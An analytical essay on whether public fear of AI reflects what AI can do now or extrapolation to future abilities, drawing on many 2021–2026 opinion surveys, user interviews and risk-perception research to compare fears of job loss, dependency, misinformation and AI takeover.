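# Whether public fear of AI is driven by current capabilities or by extrapolation of future ones

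## What separates a fear of present AI from a fear of future AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. They could be reacting to the AI they already live with, which invents facts and has put some of them out of work, or to a forecast that AI will improve until it takes most jobs or nobody can control it. Fixing the faults of today's AI should calm people if those faults drive the fear, but if the forecast drives it, better products might even make it worse.

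A fear about a supposedly immediate risk of AI can still be a forecast, so the usual division of risks into catastrophic and immediate is too coarse for sorting fears. It works well enough for comparing messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people headlines about one kind of risk or the other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, comparing human extinction with "proximate" harms such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. Gilardi, in the University of Zurich's account of the headline study, warns against an either-or debate. Fears about jobs can concern the present or the future. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had an AI interviewer question 80,508 of its users. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 18% of them raised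 economic displacement as a harm, but only 4% had seen it firsthand; the other 14% expected it. These were active users of one product, and Claude itself sorted their answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public.

### Has the harm happened, and can AI already do it?

To tell a fear of present AI from a fear of future AI, it helps to ask whether the harm has already happened to someone and whether it requires abilities that AI lacks. The second question requires distinguishing capability from diffusion. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, however few people do. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by firms, governments and individuals. Suppose a model becomes able to process insurance claims, and a year later an insurer buys it, connects it to its records and dismisses its clerks. The capability existed for a year before it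 harmed anyone.

The answers give three classes of fear:

- Harm under way: AI has already done the damage to someone.
- Harm anticipated from existing abilities: AI can already do what the person fears, and the harm will come as more people use it that way.
- Harm anticipated from future abilities: AI would first have to become able to do something it cannot do yet.

Both kinds of anticipated harm involve a forecast. People who fear the spread of existing abilities are predicting what employers, criminals or governments will do, while people who fear future abilities are predicting how the technology will develop. The Anthropic interviews put both under "expect it", so we cannot tell from them which forecast people had in mind. Anthropic says the economic worries are speculative because adoption is at an early stage, which is an explanation based on how far AI has spread.

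What counts as an existing ability depends on the date. In December 2026 the strongest public systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, work as agents that carry out long tasks alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real paid freelance projects.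 The models are still unreliable on some easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues, in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the best five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Most of the wrong answers were due to errors in visual perception.

The boundary between present and future AI abilities has moved fast. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects, so a freelance designer who feared then that AI would take over whole projects feared an ability AI almost entirely lacked. Thirteen months later, the same fear was of something AI could do about two times in five. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's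 best school-age mathematicians, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. In 2023 that was still a future ability. Polls from 2023 and 2026 can therefore use identical wording but record fear of future AI in one year and of present AI in the other.

People don't always know what AI can already do. Someone may dread the day when AI can imitate a relative's voice on the phone, unaware that it already can. Psychologically, this is a fear of the future, and if the question is what causes fear, the person's belief should determine how the fear is classified. Whether the fear is reasonable also depends on what the technology can actually do.

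### What the person is going on

A third question is what evidence people rely on, which may be their own experience, a trend they have observed, or what others say. Research on climate change suggests that more than one of these can matter at once. *Global Public Concerns about Climate Change*, an analysis of a 2021 poll in 121 countries, found that having suffered harm from severe weather, knowing someone who had, and education each predicted concern. These are correlations, and unlike with severe weather, nobody has yet experienced some of the harms people fear from AI. Still, asking about evidence separates fears that otherwise look alike, as four cases show.

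One American told Anthropic, "Yes, at my old job, they replaced me as a writer with an AI." This harm is already under way and comes from an existing ability. The evidence is the writer's own experience, though employees cannot always know why they lost a job. The same event could also make the writer fear never finding such work again. That would be a fear of anticipated harm, even though the harm requires no new AI ability, only more employers making the same choice.

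A programmer who watches AI write code has seen the ability but not the harm. If the programmer expects the firm to need fewer staff once everyone uses the tool, the fear is about wider use of a current ability. If the worry is that next year's model will also do the design work that this year's model does badly, the fear is about a future ability, and the evidence is that the programmer has seen each model do more than the one before. Seeing the ability doesn't always cause fear. A Japanese software engineer told Anthropic that they remembered the day they first felt AI had surpassed human quality in a business task as the day they left work on time to pick up their daughter from daycare.

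The truck driver who pictures driverless convoys is harder to classify, because the answer depends on a technical fact the driver may not know. If existing software can handle the driver's own route, the only remaining obstacles are permits, insurance and the price of the trucks, and the driver fears the diffusion of existing technology. If the convoys would also have to handle snow or a crowded loading yard, and the software cannot, the driver fears a future ability. The driver pictures the same thing in both cases, and unless they have seen such a truck on the road, the picture probably comes from news reports, company promises or films.

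A fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is clearly a fear of future AI, because the harm has not happened and would require abilities that AI lacks. In the Anthropic interviews, 6.7% of people raised existential risk, a category that covered uncontrollable and superintelligent AI as well as extinction. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, and people's grounds for fearing one vary. A South Korean software engineer offered an argument rather than an observation: "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." Others may rely on the word of researchers, or on having watched AI improve for several years. For those who have watched it improve, present capabilities drive a fear of future ones. The choice between "current capabilities" and "extrapolation" therefore confuses what a fear is about with what caused it.

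### Emotion, concern, probability and priority

In a report about a poll, "fear" can mean an emotion, a concern ticked on a questionnaire, an estimate of how likely a danger is, or a high place on a list of priorities. Health psychologists ask about these separately. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of brain tumours, which some people fear even though most know they are very unlikely to get one. In one study, 94 people rated 32 threats, from head lice to a serious heart attack. They were asked "How fearful are you of getting these conditions in the future?", and also how likely they were to get each condition, how vulnerable they felt, and which conditions they would eliminate first if given a limited power to do so. In a separate study of 116 people, the correlation between fear and judged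 likelihood ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the illness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The samples were small and the subject was illness, but there is no obvious reason to expect fear and judged likelihood to be much more closely related for AI.

Most polls about AI measure concern, and people can be concerned without feeling a strong emotion or thinking the risk is high. The Pew Research Center (2026) question lets people say that they feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who loses sleep over AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but that figure doesn't show how likely they think this is. Someone who puts the chance at one in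 a hundred could reasonably be very concerned.

Reporting blurs things further. Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) ranks fears by the percentage of people who say they are afraid or very afraid, so the ranking shows how common a fear is, not how strong it is. If 60 in 100 people are only slightly afraid of AI and 55 are terrified of a relative falling ill, AI ranks higher. Yet after AI entered the top ten in 2026, Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, presented the ranking as showing that AI scares Americans more than a loved one's cancer does. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the correspondent David Brancaccio called the results "really like a priority list", but people's priorities are different from both how common and how strong their fears are. Pollsters also blur such distinctions.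 YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes Democrats as especially likely to worry, and cites the 53% of them who rate AI's risks as very serious.

Part of the reason is ordinary language, and part is that asking separate questions makes a questionnaire longer. Climate researchers also sometimes use worry, concern, seriousness and perceived risk interchangeably, as Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020) observe in *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry*. In their data from 44,387 people in 23 countries, worry and the expectation of bad effects had a correlation of only 0.29. Van der Linden (2017) also discusses this measurement problem in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*.

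The usual survey question about priorities asks only about the present. Since the 1930s pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) tested four wordings on randomly chosen groups in 2009. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today, 14% when it was about the world in the future, and 25% when it was about the most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it". So a danger that few people name as a problem today can be the one they name most often when asked about the future. Other questions use the word "priority" without making people choose between issues. For example, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which eight in ten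 wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, without having to rank it against issues such as health care.

Experts' answers differ in the same way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 risks when everyone picked their top concerns, but twentieth by severity. Only specialists in a given risk rated its severity, so some of the gap may come from who answered.

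### What causes a fear and what would justify it

Knowing where a fear comes from does not settle whether it is reasonable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down arguments about AI risk into their steps, records two speakers who trace the fear of an AI takeover to a century of robot fiction and conclude that it is cultural conditioning, not a rational assessment. That conclusion does not follow even if they are right about the fiction, since a person can learn of a real danger from a film. But studios would make films about robot uprisings whether or not one was likely, so films alone are little reason to fear one and no reason to feel safe. The same study records the opposite argument, that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. This is also a claim about causes and does not show that the complacent are wrong.

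Philosophers of emotion distinguish fitting fear from warranted fear. On the account discussed in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025), fear is fitting when there is danger, understood as a probability of harm to something of value, and warranted when the person's evidence supports it. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* gives the example of someone who, through no fault of their own, falsely believes they have won the lottery, and whose joy is therefore warranted but not fitting. Similarly, a reader who trusts a careful but mistaken report that an AI system is dangerous has a warranted fear of something harmless, while someone who fears AI because of a horoscope may happen to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes an emotion's cognitive rationality, roughly whether it answers to the facts and the evidence, from its strategic rationality, which is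 whether it serves the person's ends. For example, a programmer's fear of the next model might be well supported by evidence but disrupt the programmer's sleep without helping them in any way.

If a writer fears AI after losing a job to it, the job loss is both the cause of the fear and good evidence for it. A fear of superintelligence may come from a film, but it could be justified only by an argument that starts from what AI does now and shows what it will be able to do and what harm would follow.

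## What people say they are afraid of

When Americans explain in their own words why they consider AI risky, far more describe things AI can already do than describe an AI takeover. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). It asked half the sample to type the main reason for their rating (Pew Research Center, 2025). Of the 1,515 respondents in that half who had rated the risks high, 27% wrote that AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% that it makes information less trustworthy, 17% that people may be unable to control it, 11% that people will use it for bad purposes such as scams, and 9% that it will take jobs.

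Most of the answers about eroded abilities concerned dependence on AI, laziness or thinking less (22%). Chatbots could already write a pupil's essay in 2025, so this harm could grow without any new AI ability if more people let AI think for them. Misuse doesn't depend on new abilities either. One man described criminals faking a person's voice and likeness, which software could already do. On information, 11% wrote that it is hard to tell what is real, 6% named misinformation and 3% mentioned AI's own mistakes. People had already experienced all three problems.

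Fears of future abilities are most likely to appear in the answers about control, which divide almost evenly between AI taking over (9%) and nobody having control over AI (8%). A takeover would require abilities that AI lacks. People who fear that nobody has control may only mean that there are no laws. But one man in his sixties who expected regulation to come too late also expected the technology to "advance rapidly", which is an extrapolation. People who write about AI taking over don't always mean that it will seize control. A teacher who wrote of human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us" meant curiosity and critical thinking in children.

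The job-loss category doesn't separate fears about present models from fears about future ones. Even if every answer about control or jobs expressed a fear of future abilities, those answers would come from at most 26% of the people who rated the risks high. The 9% who named a takeover amount to about 5% of all US adults. That is a minimum, because people who rated the risks as medium weren't asked and 16% of those who were asked didn't answer. When Pew Research Center asked another 421 people why they rated AI's benefits as low, the most common answer was again the erosion of human abilities, at 32%.

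A differently worded question changed the order of people's fears but gave a similar balance between present and future ones. Between April and August 2025, 4,565 people answered the polling company Civiqs' question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Mistakes and misinformation came first (21%), followed by malicious use (14%), a lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence (11%) and job loss (9%). Another 8% described an AI that becomes autonomous, often mentioning the film *Terminator*. The word "unsafe" probably makes people think of a faulty product, which would explain why dependence had only half the share it had in the Pew survey.

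Civiqs put each person under a single heading, so we can add the shares. In total, 71% named errors, misuse, dependence, deepfakes, lost privacy, bias, environmental damage or cheating at school, none of which requires a more capable AI. This total excludes autonomous AI, regulation and jobs. The figure is rough because AI helped code the answers and Civiqs left out people who did not think AI was unsafe.

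The 8% who feared an autonomous AI differed on whether the threat was in the future or already present. One wrote, "Currently, AI is not sufficiently developed to be a problem", and gave it 10 to 15 years. Another wrote that "AI is already trying to eliminate any limits humans put on it." Both feared much the same outcome, but the first was making a forecast, while the second was reacting to what they believed AI was already doing.

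Survey answers from before and after the release of ChatGPT suggest that people's experience of AI affects which harms come to mind. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* describes a survey from November 2021, a year before the release. Among the 37% who were more concerned than excited about AI, 19% gave job loss as the reason, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, 12% the loss of human connection, 8% an AI that becomes too powerful, and 7% overreliance. By 2025, after millions of people had begun to use AI for writing and homework, the share who named dependence had risen to 22%, while the share who named a takeover (9%) was about the same as the earlier share for an overpowerful AI. The questions and the groups who answered them differed between the two surveys, so only large gaps in the results mean much. Job loss fell from 19% to 9% while AI became much better at office work,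 so greater ability evidently does not always make people more likely to mention the harm it could do.

### Harms people have seen and harms they expect

Typed answers like these rarely show whether the writer has experienced the harm or is predicting it. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews with Claude users are more useful because Claude recorded whether each person spoke from experience. Experience included what people had seen happen to others, but not what they had read in the news.

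| Harm | Have seen it | Only expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost to checking AI's work, or to a faster pace | 17% | 1% |
| Unreliability | 29% | 8% |
| Cognitive atrophy (losing the ability to think for oneself) | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Economic displacement | 4% | 14% |

Of the people who raised unreliability, 79% had experienced it themselves, compared with 46% of those who raised cognitive atrophy and about one in five of those who raised job displacement. Anthropic observes that people speak from experience about personal, immediate effects and speculate about slow or society-wide ones. This may be partly because some harms are easier to notice than others. A user can catch an invented citation in a minute, but a fading skill may take months to show, and most people who keep their jobs will never see a colleague lose one to AI.

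Whether a fear is based on observation or guesswork can also depend on occupation. Teachers reported signs of cognitive atrophy more often than any other group (24%), presumably in their students, and 16% of students had noticed them too. Only 4% of tradespeople had, though they were nearly as likely as students to have learned something with AI's help. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered AI's unreliability.

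Unlike the other harms in the table, unreliability is a complaint that AI is not capable enough. A better model would give people who complain about invented facts less to complain about, but it would probably not reassure someone who expects to lose a job. It could also make emotional dependence worse, since a more helpful companion is harder to give up. Anthropic found that users who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A poll that counts all of these people as "concerned about AI" combines fears that would move in opposite directions as AI improves.

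Existential risk came last among the 13 main concerns, at 6.7%, in a separate coding of one question, which asked whether AI could be developed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Although the wording encourages people to think about the future, the most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%). People named 2.3 concerns on average, so those who complained about errors could also have mentioned extinction. The boundary of the existential risk category is uncertain, however, because some of the 21.9% who feared for human autonomy may have had in mind a loss of control that only a far more capable AI could cause. The autonomy category covered AI making decisions without oversight, as well as people becoming passive or having AI forced on them.

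The people interviewed were active users, so they had probably run into more of Claude's errors than most people and had found the product worth using anyway. The interviews left out people who dread AI enough to avoid it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns. All this should make harms people have seen a larger share of the stated concerns, and distant harms a smaller share, than among the general public.

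Surveys of the general public also find that more people are concerned about AI's harms than have experienced or observed them. Melbourne Business School reports that 78% of Australians are concerned about negative outcomes from AI, such as inaccuracy, misinformation and less human contact, and that on average 37% have experienced or observed them. Because 37% is an average over several outcomes, the share who have experienced or observed at least one could well be higher. The gap is narrower for benefits, at least internationally. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 83% of people across 47 countries expected benefits from AI and 73% had experienced or observed them. The Claude users showed the same contrast between harms and benefits. Of the 33% who mentioned AI's help with learning, nine in ten had already experienced it.

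### The Public Record and its test of dependency

Anthropic (2026) started a survey series called the Public Record to reach people who do not use AI. For the first round, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. The most common worries were job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves, or "cognitive dependency" (56%), and misinformation (52%).

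People counted as worried if they chose "somewhat worried" or anything stronger. Even by this low standard, no other harm on the list worried a majority, although each worried at least a quarter of people. AI "going rogue" must therefore have worried between a quarter and a half of them, and fewer people worried about it than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism.

Anthropic describes the most common fears as near-term and concrete, and points out that each has a precedent in an earlier technology, as when smartphones made people dependent or social media spread falsehoods. Most people may still not have experienced these harms. To check this for dependency, the company asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. If people feared dependency because they were already dependent, those who worried about it should have expected more disruption than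 those who did not. Instead, about a fifth of those who worried expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not. Of the whole sample, roughly 11% were worried and reliant, and 15% were reliant but not worried. Anthropic concludes that dependency is so far mostly an anticipatory fear.

The question is a reasonable measure of how much a person relies on AI, but a poorer measure of the harm people fear, which is losing the ability to think. An accountant's work would be greatly disrupted without spreadsheets, even if they were excellent at arithmetic. A student who has stopped learning to write might expect little disruption, either because they haven't noticed or because they have no essay due that week. The comparison between worried and unworried people is also skewed, because those who use AI most tend to worry least, so the unworried group includes more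 people who would lose something if AI disappeared. That would produce the result even if dependency had already harmed many light users.

The larger difficulty is that the disruption question covers only the person answering it, and people may fear for others. Teachers who watch a class hand in identical essays have seen the harm, even if they could easily give up AI themselves. Educators were among the occupations most worried about dependency in the Public Record. In a smaller US study that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

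The test therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's, that most people who worry about dependency are not describing their own present state. The interviews with Claude users suggest that many have seen it in their children, pupils or colleagues, since nearly half of those who raised cognitive atrophy had seen it firsthand. Whether or not they have seen it, their fear is about abilities AI already has.

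### How the form of the question changes the ranking

Among people who told Pew why they rated AI's risks as high, 9% gave job loss as the main reason, while 64% of those who went through the Public Record's list said it worried them. Both figures can be true of the same public, because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but on a checklist they also mark dangers they agree with once mentioned. The same gap appears within Pew's own sample. When Kennedy and colleagues asked all 5,023 adults directly, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, but only about 13% of adults volunteered dependence or laziness as their reason for rating the risks as high.

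A checklist can also leave out what people would have said. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes the Clearer Thinking study, in which 403 US participants rated 16 concerns that the website had compiled from statements on the internet and its staff's knowledge. The list had no item for people losing the ability to think, the most common volunteered answer in Pew's survey. It did include authoritarian control, which has no category of its own in Pew's results or Civiqs'. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, with job loss fourth, autonomous weapons sixth, the gradual ceding of control to AI seventh, superintelligence thirteenth, and the suffering of AI systems last. The top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but many neighbouring scores in the middle of the list were too close to separate in a sample of this size.

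Although a dozen other dangers ranked above superintelligence, the typical participant was still at least somewhat concerned about it. Every item except AI suffering averaged above the point on the scale marked "somewhat concerned". Travis M. suggests that AI suffering came last because it seems improbable or because people do not think AI matters morally. Superintelligence is also speculative, but well-known figures in the industry talk about it often.

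A question about extinction alone doesn't make people rank it against other dangers. Quinnipiac found in 2026 that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, about eight times the share who volunteered a takeover in Pew's survey. The two figures are compatible because a person can type "it makes people lazy" when Pew asks for the main reason and still say yes when Quinnipiac asks about human survival.

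| Survey and type of question | Job loss | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, open, only people who rated the risks high | 9% | 17% (takeover alone: 9%) |
| Civiqs, open, only people who thought AI unsafe | 9% | 8% (autonomous AI) |
| Anthropic, interviews with Claude users | 22.3% (jobs and economy) | 6.7% (existential risk) |
| Anthropic, Public Record, list of 20 harms | 64% | Between a quarter and a half (AI "going rogue") |
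| Travis M., list of 16 concerns | 4th | 13th (superintelligence) |
| Quinnipiac, direct question | Not comparable | 73% (threat to human survival) |

The table shows how much people's answers depend on the question, but its percentages have different bases and definitions, so they can't show how much more common one fear is than another. Fear of an AI escaping control ranks well below the top in every survey that let people name or mark several kinds of harm. A large majority express this fear only when the pollster asks about it separately. Answers about global warming followed a similar pattern in the 2009 experiment on the wording of the "most important problem" question.

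How much detail a question gives about a danger seems to matter much less than whether it mentions the danger at all. Travis M. reports an experiment within the Clearer Thinking study in which half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence explained why such a system might resist being switched off and raised the possible end of all life on earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants may have already made up their minds, since three-quarters said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI.

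Answers to the 16 items were also correlated. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation between people. Someone very concerned about deepfakes was likely to be very concerned about weaponised drones and superintelligence as well. A general unease about AI would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of marking the same point on every scale. In both cases, the items a person ticks on a checklist are weak evidence of which danger made them uneasy, so half of the Public Record's sample could tick misinformation even if misinformation isn't what frightens them.

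The open answers are therefore better evidence of what drives fear, because people had to name the danger themselves. But people often don't know why they feel as they do, and "it makes us lazy" is easier to type to a pollster than a vague fear of machines. An answer about what AI does now can also include an unstated prediction. A parent who writes that AI stops children from thinking may be imagining those children at twenty, with an AI that does far more of their thinking than today's can.

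## What people think AI can do, and what they expect next

A parent who pictures AI doing a grown child's thinking starts from a belief about what AI can already do. People can fear an ability that AI doesn't have, so to find the cause of a fear, we need to know what they think AI is. In February 2026, about three in ten US adults named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI, the most common answer in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

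### How good people think AI is now

Americans think AI does office work fairly well. For its Public Record survey in late 2025, Anthropic asked people how well an AI tool "could perform this task today" for each of 14 workplace tasks. Research rated highest, with 75% saying AI was as good as humans or better (the top three points on a five-point scale), and service and support rated lowest, with 44%. But even for research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

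People rate AI lower when they compare it with professionals. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,122 US citizens in August 2025, 44% thought AI was equal to or better than people who do scientific research professionally, and 37% said the same of customer service. The rating for research is lower here than on a list of office tasks, probably in large part because "research" on such a list can mean looking something up rather than running an experiment.

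Even the choice between "humans" and "the average person" in a poll question seems to affect the answers. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 43% thought AI's thinking and reasoning worse than humans' and 17% thought it better. Seven weeks later, in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 29% said that AI thinks worse than the average person and 33% that it thinks better. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in seven weeks. People may picture humans at their best when they read "humans", and someone more ordinary when they read "the average person". Answers in the July poll also varied by the kind of thinking, with more respondents putting AI ahead of people than behind on factual knowledge (44% against 18%) and, narrowly, on complex reasoning (33% against 28%), but more putting it behind on creativity (37% against 25%).

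Americans' ratings of AI's abilities have risen only slowly. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026. The share who think it gives worse advice than people fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about the same", and Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years.

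### Where the public overrates AI and where it underrates it

Many people probably overrate the reliability of a chatbot's facts because they misunderstand where those facts come from. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey in which 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each answer. Only 28% knew that it predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

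The database answer is partly right, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply, but the model still writes the reply and can make mistakes in fluent prose. Someone who imagines a database is likely to trust current AI too much, and may see little to fear in future AI, since a database does only what somebody built it to do.

It is harder to say whether people overrate AI when they call it conscious, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AIMS survey, which defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In spring 2023, 18.8% of US adults said that some existing robot or AI was sentient, 42.2% said that none was, and 39.0% were not sure. In a later wave, which ended in July, people rated large language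 models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 58 for thinking analytically, 32 for having feelings and 44 for seeking power. A person who believes that a chatbot already seeks power isn't extrapolating when they fear a takeover, even if that belief is wrong.

The public underrates AI most clearly on hard reasoning. In the same year that 43% said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, it solved famous open problems in mathematics. This view has some basis, because AI still fails on some questions that nearly everyone finds easy, especially questions about images. We would not trust a person with a proof if they could not count the cups in a photograph, but people who judge AI the same way wrongly conclude that it is bad at hard reasoning.

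A rating of AI's abilities can also be too high one year and about right the next. In August 2025, 53% of YouGov respondents said AI was at least as good as professionals at creating software. Two months later, the best AI agent failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that those respondents had overrated AI, although the index covers much more than software. The same answer is much easier to defend now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

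Some people may be judging AI by an old or free version. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. A month later, 27% told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had never used AI tools. Few people see AI do the work it does best. When Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked chatbot users for their three main uses, 41% chose answering factual questions and 4%, or about 2% of all adults, chose programming. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 because they invented facts may still expect them to do so. But pollsters usually ask how often people use AI, not which model, so we can't tell how much experience with old or free versions lowers the ratings. In July 2026, YouGov found that heavy users rated AI higher than others did on all three kinds of thinking. This is consistent with that effect, but people who think well of AI are also more likely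 to use it.

Anthropic found that people who use AI daily both at work and at home worried less than the general public about every harm on its list. So the people with the highest opinion of present AI seem to be among the least frightened by it. If fear came mainly from believing that AI is already very capable, we would expect the opposite. This comparison is weak evidence, because these users tend to be early adopters who were probably already more optimistic about technology.

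### When people expect human-level AI

Surveys that ask when AI will match people have produced answers ranging from two years to never. In the oldest of them, conducted in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about machines that could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2026, whereas AI researchers, asked about a somewhat stricter definition, had put the 50% mark at 2061. Experience of chatbots cannot explain such early dates. Some respondents may have used "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea.

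Five years later, Anthis and colleagues asked for a number of years instead of a probability. In the May to July 2023 wave, the median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years each for "human-level AI" and superintelligence. In the spring wave, the median answer to "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient?" was also five years. All these medians exclude people who answered "never". Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although the two terms usually mean much the same thing. The survey did not define AGI, and many respondents were probably guessing what the unfamiliar term meant.

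Swedes gave very different answers the following year. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024 and asked whether AI development would ever produce machines able to do every kind of job as well as a person. Of those who answered, 71.6% said it never would, and about 13% expected it within ten years. The paper's summary says AGI was projected to be more than 20 years away, but only 5.4% gave that answer. Among the minority who expected it at all, the median answer was between 11 and 15 years.

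More recent polls of Americans have asked about particular tasks or set no date. In August 2025, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals in a decade. While 57% expected it to be better at translating and 44% at creating software, 47% expected it to still be worse at running a business. Two months later, 64% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably be able to perform "any intellectual task a human can" someday.

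These surveys disagree partly because they describe different kinds of AI. Doing every kind of job includes physical work, such as nursing patients and repairing roofs, that an AI limited to intellectual tasks would not have to do. Experts' forecasts also depend on what the AI is described as doing. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey in which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation only by 2116.

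Answers also depend on how a question treats "never". When Anthis and colleagues asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8% said no. When they asked the same people to guess how many years it would take, only 10.0% chose "never". The Swedish survey put the yes-or-no question first and asked for a date only from those who said yes, which must have made "never" an easier answer. The surveys also cover different countries and years, so they cannot show whether the public's timelines have grown longer or shorter. They suggest that many people have no settled date in mind and work one out from the question's wording.

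### The Yahoo/YouGov contradiction

Puzzlingly, more Swedish respondents expected a superintelligence beyond human control (33.9%) than expected AI to do every job as well as humans (28.4%). A similar but larger gap appeared in October 2025, when Yahoo/YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true at some point.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
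|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

A majority thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and a majority thought it would likely destroy humanity. People rated each prediction separately, so these could be mostly different people. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% must have called both likely, but the overlap could be close to that minimum. Possibly no one answered "very likely" to both.

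The two beliefs can also be consistent, because a technology can be deadly without being intelligent. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote about the poll in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), would have answered mostly as the majority did. Hildenbrand thinks machinery has no intelligence of its own, but fears that scammers and others who misuse AI could put humanity on the path to extinction. This explanation works less well for the 63% who expected AI to become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it". At least 24% must have rated both that outcome and AI never surpassing human intelligence as likely. A system could be hard to switch off without being very intelligent, but it is doubtful that a quarter of the public had such a system in mind.

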